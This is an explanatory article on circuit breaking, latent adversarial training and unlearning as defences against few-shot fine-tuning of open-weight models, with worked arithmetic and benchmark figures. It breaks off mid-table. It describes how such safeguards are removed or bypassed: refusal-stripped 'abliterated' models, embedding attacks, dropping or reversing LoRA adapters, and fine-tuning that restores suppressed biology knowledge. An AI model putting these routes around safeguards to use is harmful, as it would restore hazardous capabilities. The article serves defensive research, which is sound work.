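# Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training as defences against few-shot fine-tuning of open-weight models

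## What is a few-shot fine-tuning attack on an open-weight model?

In a few-shot fine-tuning attack, someone downloads an open-weight model and trains it on a small number of examples, from a handful to some hundreds, to bring back knowledge that its developer suppressed. Developers suppress knowledge they consider hazardous, such as knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training are two methods for doing this. Developers apply them after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Both methods change the model's parameters, so the published model includes the protection, but anyone who downloads the model can change those parameters again with further training.

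### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them. The model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer of the network uses its weights to compute new vectors from the ones it receives, then passes them to the next layer. The vectors passed between layers are the model's activations, which some papers call latents or representations. The model uses the same weights for every question, but its activations depend on the text it is processing.

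Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of texts. At each step, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of examples, and the training program measures the error, computes how to change each weight to reduce it, and adjusts all the weights slightly. A variant called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices instead. LoRA replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has only a few columns (say, 16) and *A* has the same number of rows. For a *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Attackers and defenders both use LoRA, and circuit breaking is implemented with it.

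### What changes once the weights are public

A company that keeps its weights private offers the model through a website or a programming interface. It can update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what, as *Guardrails Under Test* (Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, July 2026) explains. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and share. Nobody can recall the copies, and because they run on users' own machines, the developer can't see what people ask them.

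In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering training data, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) call this freedom to modify the model the defining challenge of open-weight safety. The attacker can change any of the weights and try again as often as patience and money allow. Attackers usually lack the means to pretrain a capable model from scratch, which is why someone else's model is worth attacking. The developer has one chance to build in the safeguard, before release, and can't repair it in copies that people have already downloaded.

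A developer can attack its own model before others do. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), OpenAI described fine-tuning its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, but the result fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. This training went far beyond a few examples, since it included reinforcement learning with web browsing. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no tampering attacks, which alter a model's weights or activations.

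### How to measure the size of an attack

An attack's size depends mostly on how many different examples it uses, how many of them go into each batch, and how many steps it runs. If an attacker has 128 examples and trains in batches of 64, one pass through the data takes 128 / 64 = 2 steps, so an attack of 16 steps uses every example eight times.

One of Che and colleagues' attacks also has 16 steps, but it uses 64 examples in batches of 8 and goes through them twice. Counting repeats, the model processes 16 × 8 = 128 examples, against 16 × 64 = 1,024 in the case above, so attacks with the same number of steps can differ eightfold in the number of examples processed. The amount of training text also depends on the length of the examples. With a limit of 512 tokens each, 64 examples contain at most about 33,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion.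 The learning rate, which scales how far each step moves the weights, can also make a short attack strong or a long one weak.

Researchers tend to measure tamper resistance in steps. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* defines it as the number of adversarial fine-tuning steps that a safeguard withstands before the dangerous capability returns. "Adversarial" refers to the attacker's choice of data, but benign fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text can also weaken a safeguard. Step counts from two papers are comparable only if the batches, data and learning rates are similar. Even a single paper can report them inconsistently. For example, Che and colleagues give a maximum of 16 steps and 128 examples for their fine-tuning attacks in the main text, but their appendix lists some with 400 examples and up to 50 steps.

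### Few-shot fine-tuning and few-shot prompting

Researchers use "few-shot" to describe both prompting and fine-tuning. In few-shot prompting, a user puts some example questions and answers in the prompt before the question they want answered. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the prompt. In few-shot fine-tuning, the attacker trains the model on the examples, which changes its weights, and can then save and share the altered model.

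The terminology does little to distinguish them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), an early demonstration of the problem, uses "100-shot" to mean training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples. After this training, the model again produced kinds of harmful content that OpenAI had shown its safety training to prevent. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, so the danger does not depend on open weights, but when the weights are open there is no provider who might notice the attack.

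A safeguard that resists prompting can still fail against fine-tuning. Che and colleagues tested both attacks on models from which they had tried to remove biological knowledge. Many-shot prompting, which is few-shot prompting with a much longer list of examples, consistently failed to recover the knowledge, while fine-tuning brought much of it back within 16 steps.

### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

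Most chat models owe their safety largely to refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them. In October 2026, Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research organisation, described her team's tests of several open-weight models. She said the models were close to frontier models in capability and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", though she gave no figure. She also said that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long path to an attack, which would still require materials, laboratory work and a means of release.

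Altered models are also widely available. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. These are models whose weights somebody has changed so that they no longer refuse requests. By around the start of October there were more than 8,000, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The 8,000 figure comes from a search phrase, and a listing may be one of many variants of the same model, so the counts are better evidence of growth than of how many distinct models exist. They also don't measure how many people use the models.

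Removing a model's refusals does not add knowledge, so a model that had never learned a dangerous fact, or had truly lost it, would answer but get it wrong. This is the argument for *unlearning*, which means training a finished model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an unlearned model is inherently safer than one that refuses, because a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals) cannot extract knowledge the model lacks.

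They had closed models in mind, though. A provider who lets customers fine-tune a closed model can apply unlearning again before serving the result. With an open-weight model, the attacker fine-tunes after the developer has done any unlearning.

Unlearning needs two collections of text. The *forget set* contains the knowledge the developer wants to suppress, and the *retain set* contains text on which the model should behave as before. Without a retain set, the easiest way for training to lower a model's virology score would be to make the model worse at everything. Che and colleagues used 1,600 passages from biology papers as the forget set and up to 1,600 passages from Wikipedia as the retain set. Some of their models still lost general ability and struggled to write fluent sentences, so a low score on hazardous questions is weak evidence of selective unlearning unless one also tests the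 model's other abilities.

### WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Because researchers cannot publish a test made of real weapons knowledge, most work in this field relies on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark that Li and colleagues released. Specialists wrote the questions, which cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or is part of hazardous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and Li and colleagues removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

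Every question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with eight billion parameters, scores 70% before any unlearning. A successful defence should lower such a model's score to about 25% and keep it there under attack.

A low score on the test is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that a weapon-maker would need, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Some outside evidence supports using the test as a proxy. Across the 65 models in the unlearning experiments of Che and colleagues, WMDP-Bio scores had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on a separate biology evaluation from the UK government's AI Security Institute. That correlation is fair but far from perfect, so a recovery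 of 20 points on WMDP-Bio does not translate into any known amount of practical help for an attacker.

### The wrapper finding

A model that scores 25% may have lost the knowledge, or the knowledge may still be in its weights even though the questions no longer elicit it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied how fine-tuning affects abilities a model already has, using models small enough for them to examine the internal workings.

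In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a small network to count certain letters in a string, mostly *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In the most informative version, every string in the fine-tuning data had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. When it had seen very few *b* questions in pretraining, this is in effect what it learned. Jain and colleagues call the thin added part a *wrapper*. The network no longer gave the count of *a* as its answer, but a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) could still recover that count, and deleting between 5 and 15 neurons was enough to improve the network's answers on the original task.

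They then turned to language models that write short children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories with various features, then fine-tuned them to stop them writing plot twists. One fine-tuning method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%. When the researchers trained this model to write twists again, the share rose to 56% after 30 steps. A comparison model, which had never seen stories with twists in pretraining, also started at 12% but reached only 31% after 30 steps. By 3,000 steps the comparison model had caught up, with twists in 81% of its stories against 75% for the other model.

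The comparison model makes this experiment useful for thinking about safeguards, because an attacker with enough data and training steps can teach a model almost anything, including things it never knew. If the suppressed ability comes back much faster than a fresh model acquires it, the safeguard has hidden the ability but left most of it in place.

How far the finding applies to large models is less certain, because the networks were tiny and the tasks artificial. All but one of the percentages in the story experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, allowing for rounding, which suggests that each is based on a small sample of stories. In the counting task, the probe lost accuracy when fine-tuning used a tenfold higher learning rate on a network with little earlier training in counting *b*. So fine-tuning can change more than a thin wrapper under some conditions, which leaves some scope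 for a defence.

Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training both try to target the harmful abilities beneath a model's surface behaviour. According to O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking aims to scramble the model's internal processing of harmful text so that a linear probe can't extract information from it. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations to draw out hidden abilities, then trains the model against whatever appears. Filtering the pretraining data aims to keep the model from learning these abilities, by removing most of the hazardous documents before training.

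## How does circuit breaking suppress hazardous knowledge?

Circuit breaking is a form of training that changes the activations a model computes on harmful text so that its later layers can no longer use them to produce a useful answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a defence against jailbreaks, and other researchers later used it for unlearning. When a circuit-broken model starts to write something harmful, its output should turn into meaningless text.

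Training a model against known jailbreaks often leaves it open to new ones. The model has to compute the internal states that lead to a harmful answer whatever prompt an attacker uses, so Zou and colleagues argue that a defence should disrupt those states. Such a defence needs good examples of harmful output, but its developers don't have to foresee the prompt. It also gets many chances to work, because the model writes its answer one token at a time and the attacker needs it to keep producing harmful output throughout.

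Circuit breaking is a family of techniques. The main one, which researchers have also used to suppress biology knowledge, is *representation rerouting* (RR).

### Two copies of the model and two sets of text

RR uses two copies of the same model. One stays frozen and provides the original activations for comparison. The other has LoRA adapters, and training changes only those. Zou and colleagues chose LoRA over changing the weights directly because it made training more stable and preserved more of the model's ordinary behaviour.

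Training also needs a set of harmful texts, called the circuit breaker set, and a set of harmless texts, called the retain set. To make the harmful set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers, then dropped any that closely resembled the questions in their test. Their retain set contained ordinary conversations and a collection of prompts that test for exaggerated refusal.

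Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the two language models they treated, already refused many harmful requests. When it prepares to refuse a request, its activations are not the ones the defence needs to change. Zou and colleagues therefore added examples that contained only the harmful answer, without the request. This lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also included examples of refusals in the retain set. Without the refusals, attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time, but the model lost some of its general ability.

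### One training step

At each step, the training program does the following:

1. It draws a batch of harmful texts and a batch of harmless ones.
2. It runs both copies of the model on both batches and records the activations at chosen layers. For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues chose layers 10 and 20.
3. On the harmful texts, it computes the *rerouting loss*, which is high when the new activations point in the same direction as the original ones.
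4. On the harmless texts, it computes the *retain loss*, which is high when the new activations have moved away from the original ones.
5. It multiplies each loss by a weight, adds the two together and adjusts the adapters to reduce the sum.

If *a* is an original activation on harmful text and *a′* is the new one, the rerouting loss is

ReLU(cos(*a*, *a′*)), where cos(*a*, *a′*) = (*a* · *a′*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*a′*‖).

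The cosine similarity, cos(*a*, *a′*), measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with 0.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the original activation is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3). Both have length 5, and their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The table shows other cases.

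| New activation | Cosine similarity with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

The rerouting loss depends only on an activation's direction, so doubling the activation from (3, 4) to (6, 8) doesn't change the loss. Rotating (3, 4) by a right angle, to (−4, 3), reduces the loss to 0. The opposite activation, (−3, −4), has a cosine similarity of −1 with the original, which ReLU also turns into 0, so rotating an activation past a right angle doesn't lower the loss further.

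The retain loss is the ordinary (L2) distance between the original activation *b* and the new activation *b′* on harmless text, ‖*b* − *b′*‖. If *b* is (3, 4) and *b′* is (4, 3), the distance is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. If *b′* is (6, 8), the distance is 5, although the direction hasn't changed. The retain loss therefore penalises changes to both the direction and the length of activations on harmless text, whereas training on harmful text only pushes activations away from their original direction.

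Training gradually shifts weight from the rerouting loss to the retain loss. At step *t* of *T*, the rerouting loss has weight *c*ₛ = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) and the retain loss has weight *c*ᵣ = α*t*/2*T*, where Zou and colleagues set α to 10 for Llama-3-8B. They trained for 150 steps, so the rerouting and retain weights were about 9.97 and 0.03 at the first step, 7.5 and 2.5 at step 75, and 5 and 5 at the end. With a rerouting loss of 0.96 and a retain loss of 1.41, the total loss at step 75 would be 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 1.41, or about 10.7.

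The retain loss has almost no weight at the start, when it is barely needed. The adapters begin with no effect, so the two copies of the model compute the same activations and the distance between them is 0. As rerouting begins to disturb the activations on harmless text as well, the retain loss gains weight and pulls them back. With batches of 16, the whole procedure took 20 minutes on one A100 data-centre graphics processor.

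### Why a right angle?

During pretraining, the later layers of a model learned to work with the original activations. An activation at a right angle to the original has no component in the original direction, so a later layer that reads along that direction receives no signal from it. Zou and colleagues aimed for a right angle to make the new activation as unhelpful as possible for producing the harmful output, and they found that this target gave the best balance between robustness and preserved ability.

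An activation pointing the opposite way from the original would be a worse target than one at a right angle to it. The vector (−3, −4) contains the same information as (3, 4), and a later layer could recover it by reversing the sign of its own weights. The rerouting loss doesn't penalise opposite activations, but most activations should stop near a right angle, because training starts from a cosine similarity of 1 and the loss has no slope once the similarity reaches 0.

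RR grew out of an earlier method, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which Li and colleagues released with the WMDP benchmark. RMU also compares a trained model with a frozen original, but it pushes all activations on hazardous text towards a single random target, *cu*. Here *u* is a random vector of length 1, chosen before training and kept fixed, and *c* is a constant. The forget loss is the squared distance between the new activation and this target, ‖*a′* − *cu*‖², averaged over the tokens. A large *c* makes the activations unusually long, and Li and colleagues found that later layers have trouble processing them.

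In the two-number example, if *u* is (0.8, 0.6) and *c* is 20, the RMU target is (16, 12). An activation that reaches this target has an RMU loss of 0, but its cosine similarity with the original (3, 4) is 0.96, so its rerouting loss is high. The activation (−4, 3) has a rerouting loss of 0 but an RMU loss of 20² + 9² = 481. Using only two dimensions exaggerates the contrast, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is likely to be nearly at right angles to the original. The main practical difference is probably that RMU moves the activations for all hazardous text towards one distant point, whereas RR lets each activation settle anywhere at right angles to its original.

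When Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss in place of their own, training failed to converge on Llama-3-8B. It did converge on Mistral-7B, where attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 7.0% for RR's right-angle target. But the RMU version scored lower than RR, 7.1 against 7.5, on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following marked out of 10.

To check whether training had changed the activations as intended, Zou and colleagues gave the circuit-broken Llama model the opening words of a harmful answer and compared its activations with those of the original model. The activations were still very similar at layer 5, but the cosine similarities changed sharply from layer 10 onwards, before the model had generated any text. The activations' norms also often grew much larger, although the rerouting loss doesn't control them. With Mistral and a lightly disguised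 opening, the change came only after the model had begun to write, so a circuit-broken model can produce the start of a harmful answer before its text becomes incoherent.

### The jailbreak results and the reply

In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful requests under ten conditions, nine with attacks and one without. RR lowered the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the MT-Bench score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. Success rates fell most for the attacks that had worked best against refusal training. For example, supplying the opening words of the answer worked on Llama 84.9% of the time before RR and 3.3% after.

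After circuit breaking, the Llama model refused 6.2% of 500 non-toxic requests from real conversations, up from 2.2%.

Zou and colleagues also tested a small classifier that reads the model's activations without changing them and stops the answer if it detects harm. Across five conditions, the better of two classifiers reduced average attack success on Llama to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for RR. The attackers in that test didn't know about the classifier. A more basic problem for open-weight models is that anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out, whereas RR at least puts the defence into the model's own computation.

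One of the nine attacks targeted the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. Zou and colleagues reported that this attack succeeded 15.7% of the time against the circuit-broken Mistral model and 9.6% against the Llama model. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the test with a stronger evaluation and reached a 100% success rate on both. They stressed that the weakness was not specific to circuit breakers, since the same evaluation also reached 100% on three models without them.

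Embedding attacks are of little use against a closed model, because its users can send only text, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can feed it any vectors. An embedding attack doesn't change the weights, so if a circuit-broken model produces harmful answers under such an attack, circuit breaking has not removed its ability to produce them. However, the test measured whether the models complied with harmful requests, not how much expert knowledge they had kept.

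None of the ten conditions in the original evaluation involved fine-tuning, so the 3.8% figure does not measure resistance to it.

### From harmful answers to biology knowledge

Zou and colleagues developed circuit breaking to stop a model from ever completing certain kinds of answer. Unlearning is broader, since it aims to make the model do badly on a whole subject, however innocently someone phrases the question. The algorithm can stay the same, and only the training texts need to change, from harmful conversations to documents about the hazardous subject.

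Che and colleagues applied RR this way to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with their biology passages as the forget set and their Wikipedia passages as the retain set. They kept layers 10 and 20 and an α of 10 from the original work, and used adapters of rank 16, which means *B* has 16 columns.

Li and colleagues collected biology texts to help RMU preserve harmless biology knowledge, but found that it worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. They therefore used general text instead. If the two sets are too similar, training on the retain set can reteach the model what it is supposed to lose. With general text, RMU kept most of a model's knowledge of college biology but also removed much of its knowledge of introductory virology. RR with the same kind of retain set runs a similar risk, because Wikipedia passages give the model little information about where hazardous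 virology ends and ordinary virology begins.

Che and colleagues found that, before any attack, RR lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 64% to 61%. The most effective of five prompt-based attacks raised the WMDP-Bio score to just 28%.

Che and colleagues combined such figures into an unlearning score, which is the drop in WMDP-Bio minus the drop in general ability, divided by the largest WMDP-Bio drop that could be expected. General ability is a weighted average of three tests, with MT-Bench counting for half. For RR, WMDP-Bio fell by 0.44, general ability fell by about 0.01 and the largest expected drop was 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. Its score was therefore (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or about 0.96, the best of the eight methods. RMU also reached 26% on WMDP-Bio but scored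 0.84, mainly because it did more damage to the model's conversational ability.

These scores may somewhat overstate how well the method works. Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from papers that the question writers had used for WMDP-Bio, so the training text and the test questions match unusually well. A developer trying to suppress real weapons knowledge would have to guess which documents matter. In the jailbreak experiments, Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm and found that protection depended heavily on how close the training examples were to the harm in the test. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Circuit breaking may therefore leave much of the model's original activations intact for hazardous biology that the forget set doesn't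 cover.

O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their own 6.9-billion-parameter models as a baseline for comparison with data filtering. They trained adapters at layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, which spreads the changes over most of the model's depth. A second version, CB+LAT, adds latent adversarial training.

### An attacker who holds the weights

The circuit-breaking algorithm gives some reasons to expect that fine-tuning could weaken the defence. These reasons are inferred from how the training works rather than from experiments, and they aren't enough to predict how many fine-tuning steps an attacker would need.

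At every training step, the program computes both losses using the current adapters. Neither loss includes a simulated weight update, so neither depends on how the model would respond to further training. Two circuit-broken models with identical activations on all the training texts would therefore have the same loss, even if one regained its biology knowledge after 5 steps of fine-tuning and the other after 5,000. Because the procedure would not favour the more durable model, any resistance to fine-tuning is a by-product of training for something else.

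The adapters also leave the original weights intact, since LoRA only adds *BA* to each weight matrix *W*. If the developer published the adapters as a separate file, an attacker could choose not to load them. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) found that removing the rerouting adapter from a circuit-broken model restored the earlier model, and described the capability as "gated, not destroyed".

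A sensible developer would publish only the sum *W* + *BA*, so that an attacker can't tell which part came from the defence. But adding −*BA* to the sum still recovers *W* exactly, and if the defender's adapter had rank 16, this repair has rank 16 at most. An attacker who fine-tunes with LoRA at rank 16, as Che and colleagues did, is therefore searching among changes that include a complete reversal of the defence, provided that the attack covers the same matrices. The attacker doesn't need to find that exact change, since any change that roughly restores the original activations on biology text would be enough. This argument doesn't establish whether a few dozen examples are enough to find one.

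Much of the network needs no repair. In Zou and colleagues' version of Llama-3-8B, the adapters stop at layer 20, so the last 11 of its 32 layers are unchanged and can still process the original activations if fine-tuning restores them. Circuit breaking also makes the model bad at predicting hazardous text, so it will make large errors at first in ordinary training on such text. These errors tend to push the weights strongly in the direction the attacker wants. A model that had never learned the subject would also make large errors, but it would probably improve more slowly, as the comparison model did in Jain and colleagues' story experiment.

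Li and colleagues raised a similar doubt about their own method, RMU, which changes only three layers. They suggested that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it. O'Brien and colleagues' adapters affect more of the model, so an attacker has more to undo, but they are also added to weights that acquired the biological knowledge during pretraining.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to undo circuit breaking, because the untreated model is also available. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the original instead of the circuit-broken version. EleutherAI, the research group that released O'Brien and colleagues' models, likewise lists the untreated model next to the one with CB+LAT on its page *deep ignorance unfiltered*. Researchers need both versions for comparison, but a developer who relied on circuit breaking to protect a real release would have to keep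 the untreated weights secret for as long as the knowledge in them remained dangerous.

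## What does latent adversarial training add?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave well while an optimisation procedure, called the *adversary*, perturbs its activations to make it behave badly. Circuit breaking computes its losses on unperturbed activations, so a small perturbation may still restore the suppressed knowledge after training. In LAT, the adversary searches for such perturbations during training, and the weights change until they stop working. Developers combine LAT with a method that supplies the training objective, such as refusal training, unlearning or circuit breaking. The published model does not include the adversary.

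Ordinary adversarial training perturbs a model's inputs, while latent adversarial training perturbs its activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that a model has too many possible inputs to search them all. Its activations represent text in a more compressed and abstract form, so a failure that is hard to trigger with a prompt may be easier to trigger by changing the activations. The adversary can also create activations that no real text would produce, so the training can cover failures that developers have not found a prompt for.

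### Two nested optimisations

To write LAT as a formula, split the network at the layer that the adversary perturbs. The earlier layers, *f*, turn a text *x* into activations *f*(*x*), and the later layers, *g*, turn those activations into a prediction. All the weights together are θ, the output that the developer wants is *y*, and the loss *L* is high when the model gives *y* a low probability. In the *untargeted* form that Casper and colleagues used, LAT solves

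min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ), *y*ᵢ) ], subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

In the inner maximisation, the weights are fixed and the adversary finds a perturbation δᵢ for each example *i* that makes the desired output as unlikely as possible within the size limit ε. In the outer minimisation, the perturbations are fixed and the training program adjusts the weights to make the desired output likely again. The two steps alternate from batch to batch because each change to the weights can create a new weakness.

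An untargeted adversary succeeds if the model does anything other than what the developer wants, so it may only push the model into writing nonsense. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a specific bad output to aim for, *ỹ*. In this *targeted* form the two problems are:

- Inner: min over δᵢ of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ), *ỹ*ᵢ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.
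- Outer: min over θ of Σᵢ *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ), *y*ᵢ), using the δᵢ that the inner problem found.

For a harmful request, *y* might be a refusal and *ỹ* a helpful answer. Targeted LAT therefore needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to remove, unlike untargeted LAT. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two as defences against jailbreaks, untargeted LAT gave similar or slightly worse protection in most cases. It did much worse against two attacks, one that supplies the opening words of the answer and one that uses gradients to search for a string of characters that stops the model from refusing.

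### The bound, the search and the choice of layers

The size limit usually applies to the perturbation's ordinary (L2) length. Without a limit, the adversary could replace an activation with anything, and no weights could guarantee good behaviour. Even with a limit, the adversary can be too strong. In one unlearning experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues had to use a smaller limit when they perturbed an earlier layer, because otherwise the model failed to unlearn.

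The right value of ε is hard to work out in advance, partly because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A perturbation of length 1 can be trivial in one direction and extreme in another. Casper and colleagues found the size of a perturbation hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way, and Sheshadri's team tried a range of values in every experiment. Both teams also tried rescaling the bound to allow for the variation between directions. Casper's team saw no clear difference. Sheshadri's rescaled version, which also trained low-rank adapters, unlearned less but did less damage to general ability.

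The adversary usually searches by *projected gradient descent*. At each step, it computes how the loss changes with each component of δ and moves δ in the direction that helps it most. If δ is then longer than ε, the adversary scales it back to length ε.

LAT is also sensitive to the choice of layer. Casper and colleagues perturbed only the fourth of 32 layers in Llama-2-7B-chat. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers at once, with a separate bound on the perturbation at each layer, and chose four layers spread evenly through the network. For the same Llama model, they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 in their jailbreak experiments. In both papers the adversary changes the *residual stream*, the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to.

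### A small example

Suppose the last part of a model computes a score *w* · *h* from an activation *h* and gives a harmful answer whenever the score is above 0. If *w* is (3, 4) and *h* is (2, −2), the score is 3 × 2 − 4 × 2 = −2, so the answer is harmless.

A perturbation δ raises the score by *w* · δ. Among all perturbations of length ε, the one in the direction of *w* raises it most, by ε‖*w*‖. Since *w* has length 5, this is 5ε.

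| Bound ε | Worst perturbation | Rise in score | New score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.18, 0.24) | 1.5 | −0.5 | harmless |
| 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) | 2.0 | 0 | on the boundary |
| 0.5 | (0.30, 0.40) | 2.5 | 0.5 | harmful |

Projected gradient descent finds these perturbations. The score rises fastest in the direction (3, 4), and a step of 0.2 times that vector gives δ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If ε is 0.5, δ is twice the allowed length, so the adversary halves it to (0.3, 0.4), the worst case in the table. A real network isn't linear, so the best direction changes as δ grows and the search takes several steps.

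With ε at 0.3, the model already withstands the adversary. With ε at 0.5 it fails, so the outer step has to change the weights. Training has to move the activation farther from the boundary, because shrinking *w* is not enough. If *w* were (1.5, 2), the score would be −1, the worst perturbation would add 1.25, and the answer would still be harmful. If training instead changes the earlier layers so that *h* becomes (1.88, −2.16), the score becomes −3. The worst perturbation of size 0.5 then raises the score only to −0.5, and the adversary needs a perturbation longer than 0.6 to succeed, up from 0.4.

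### Why this might slow fine-tuning, and why it can fail

Fine-tuning changes the weights, which changes the activations. A shift in *h* affects the later layers in the same way whether an adversary added it directly or fine-tuning the earlier layers caused it. A model that behaves well under every shift of up to 0.5 should therefore also withstand any fine-tuning of the earlier layers that moves *h* by no more than 0.5.

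Suppose that each fine-tuning step moves *h* by 0.05, straight towards the boundary. The original activation reaches the boundary after 0.4 / 0.05 = 8 steps, and the one trained with LAT after 0.6 / 0.05 = 12, so LAT makes the attack 50% longer. After 13 steps *h* has moved 0.65, the score is −3 + 5 × 0.65 = 0.25, and the answer is harmful. The adversary never produced a shift this large in training, so the model was not trained to withstand it. An attacker who has already run 12 steps can run a thirteenth with almost no extra effort.

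The attacker can also change the later layers. If fine-tuning turns *w* from (3, 4) into (3, 2), the score becomes 3 × 1.88 − 2 × 2.16 = 1.32, even though *h* hasn't changed. Perturbing several layers during training may help, because changing the weights of one layer shifts the activations of the next. But fine-tuning can make small changes to every layer, and these can add up.

In latent adversarial training, the adversary designs a separate perturbation to the model's activations for each example, while a fine-tuning attacker has to find a single change to the weights that works on all the relevant text. The training adversary is therefore stronger than the attacker when both shift the activations by the same amount, so a model that withstands it may have some margin against fine-tuning.

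This reasoning rests on a two-number model, which can't predict how many steps a real model would withstand. Casper and colleagues state that they perturb activations to prepare a model for unforeseen inputs, not to defend against an attacker who can reach the activations. They did not design LAT to resist fine-tuning either, but Sheshadri's team did test it against fine-tuning.

### Adding LAT to three unlearning methods

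Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted LAT to three unlearning methods. Two were meant to suppress the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests, and the third to make a model forget the Harry Potter books.

The first method was *gradient ascent* (GA), which trains a model to predict the forget set badly. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, the loss in their version is −log(1 − *p*). This is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.9 and about 0.1 when *p* is 0.1, so the pressure to change fades once the model predicts the text poorly, even though it may still hold the knowledge. In GA-LAT, the adversary perturbs the activations to make the forget text easier to predict. If this raises *p* from 0.1 back to 0.6, the loss rises to about 0.9, and the pressure to change increases again.

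The second method was RMU, which moves activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector. RMU-LAT again optimises the adversary's perturbation to make the model predict the forget text, and trains the model to move its activations towards the random vector despite the perturbation. The adversary worked best at the layer just before the one where RMU measures the distance to that vector.

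Both methods started from Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model with seven billion parameters, and used Wikipedia text as the retain set. The table gives percentage scores averaged over three training runs. AGIEval is a second test of general ability, drawn from exams written for people. The "relearned" columns give scores after a fine-tuning attack.

| Model | MMLU | AGIEval | WMDP-Bio | Bio, relearned | WMDP-Cyber | Cyber, relearned |
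|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 59.9 | 39.5 | 62.5 | – | 43.2 | – |
| GA | 48.0 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 63.0 | 30.1 | 42.2 |
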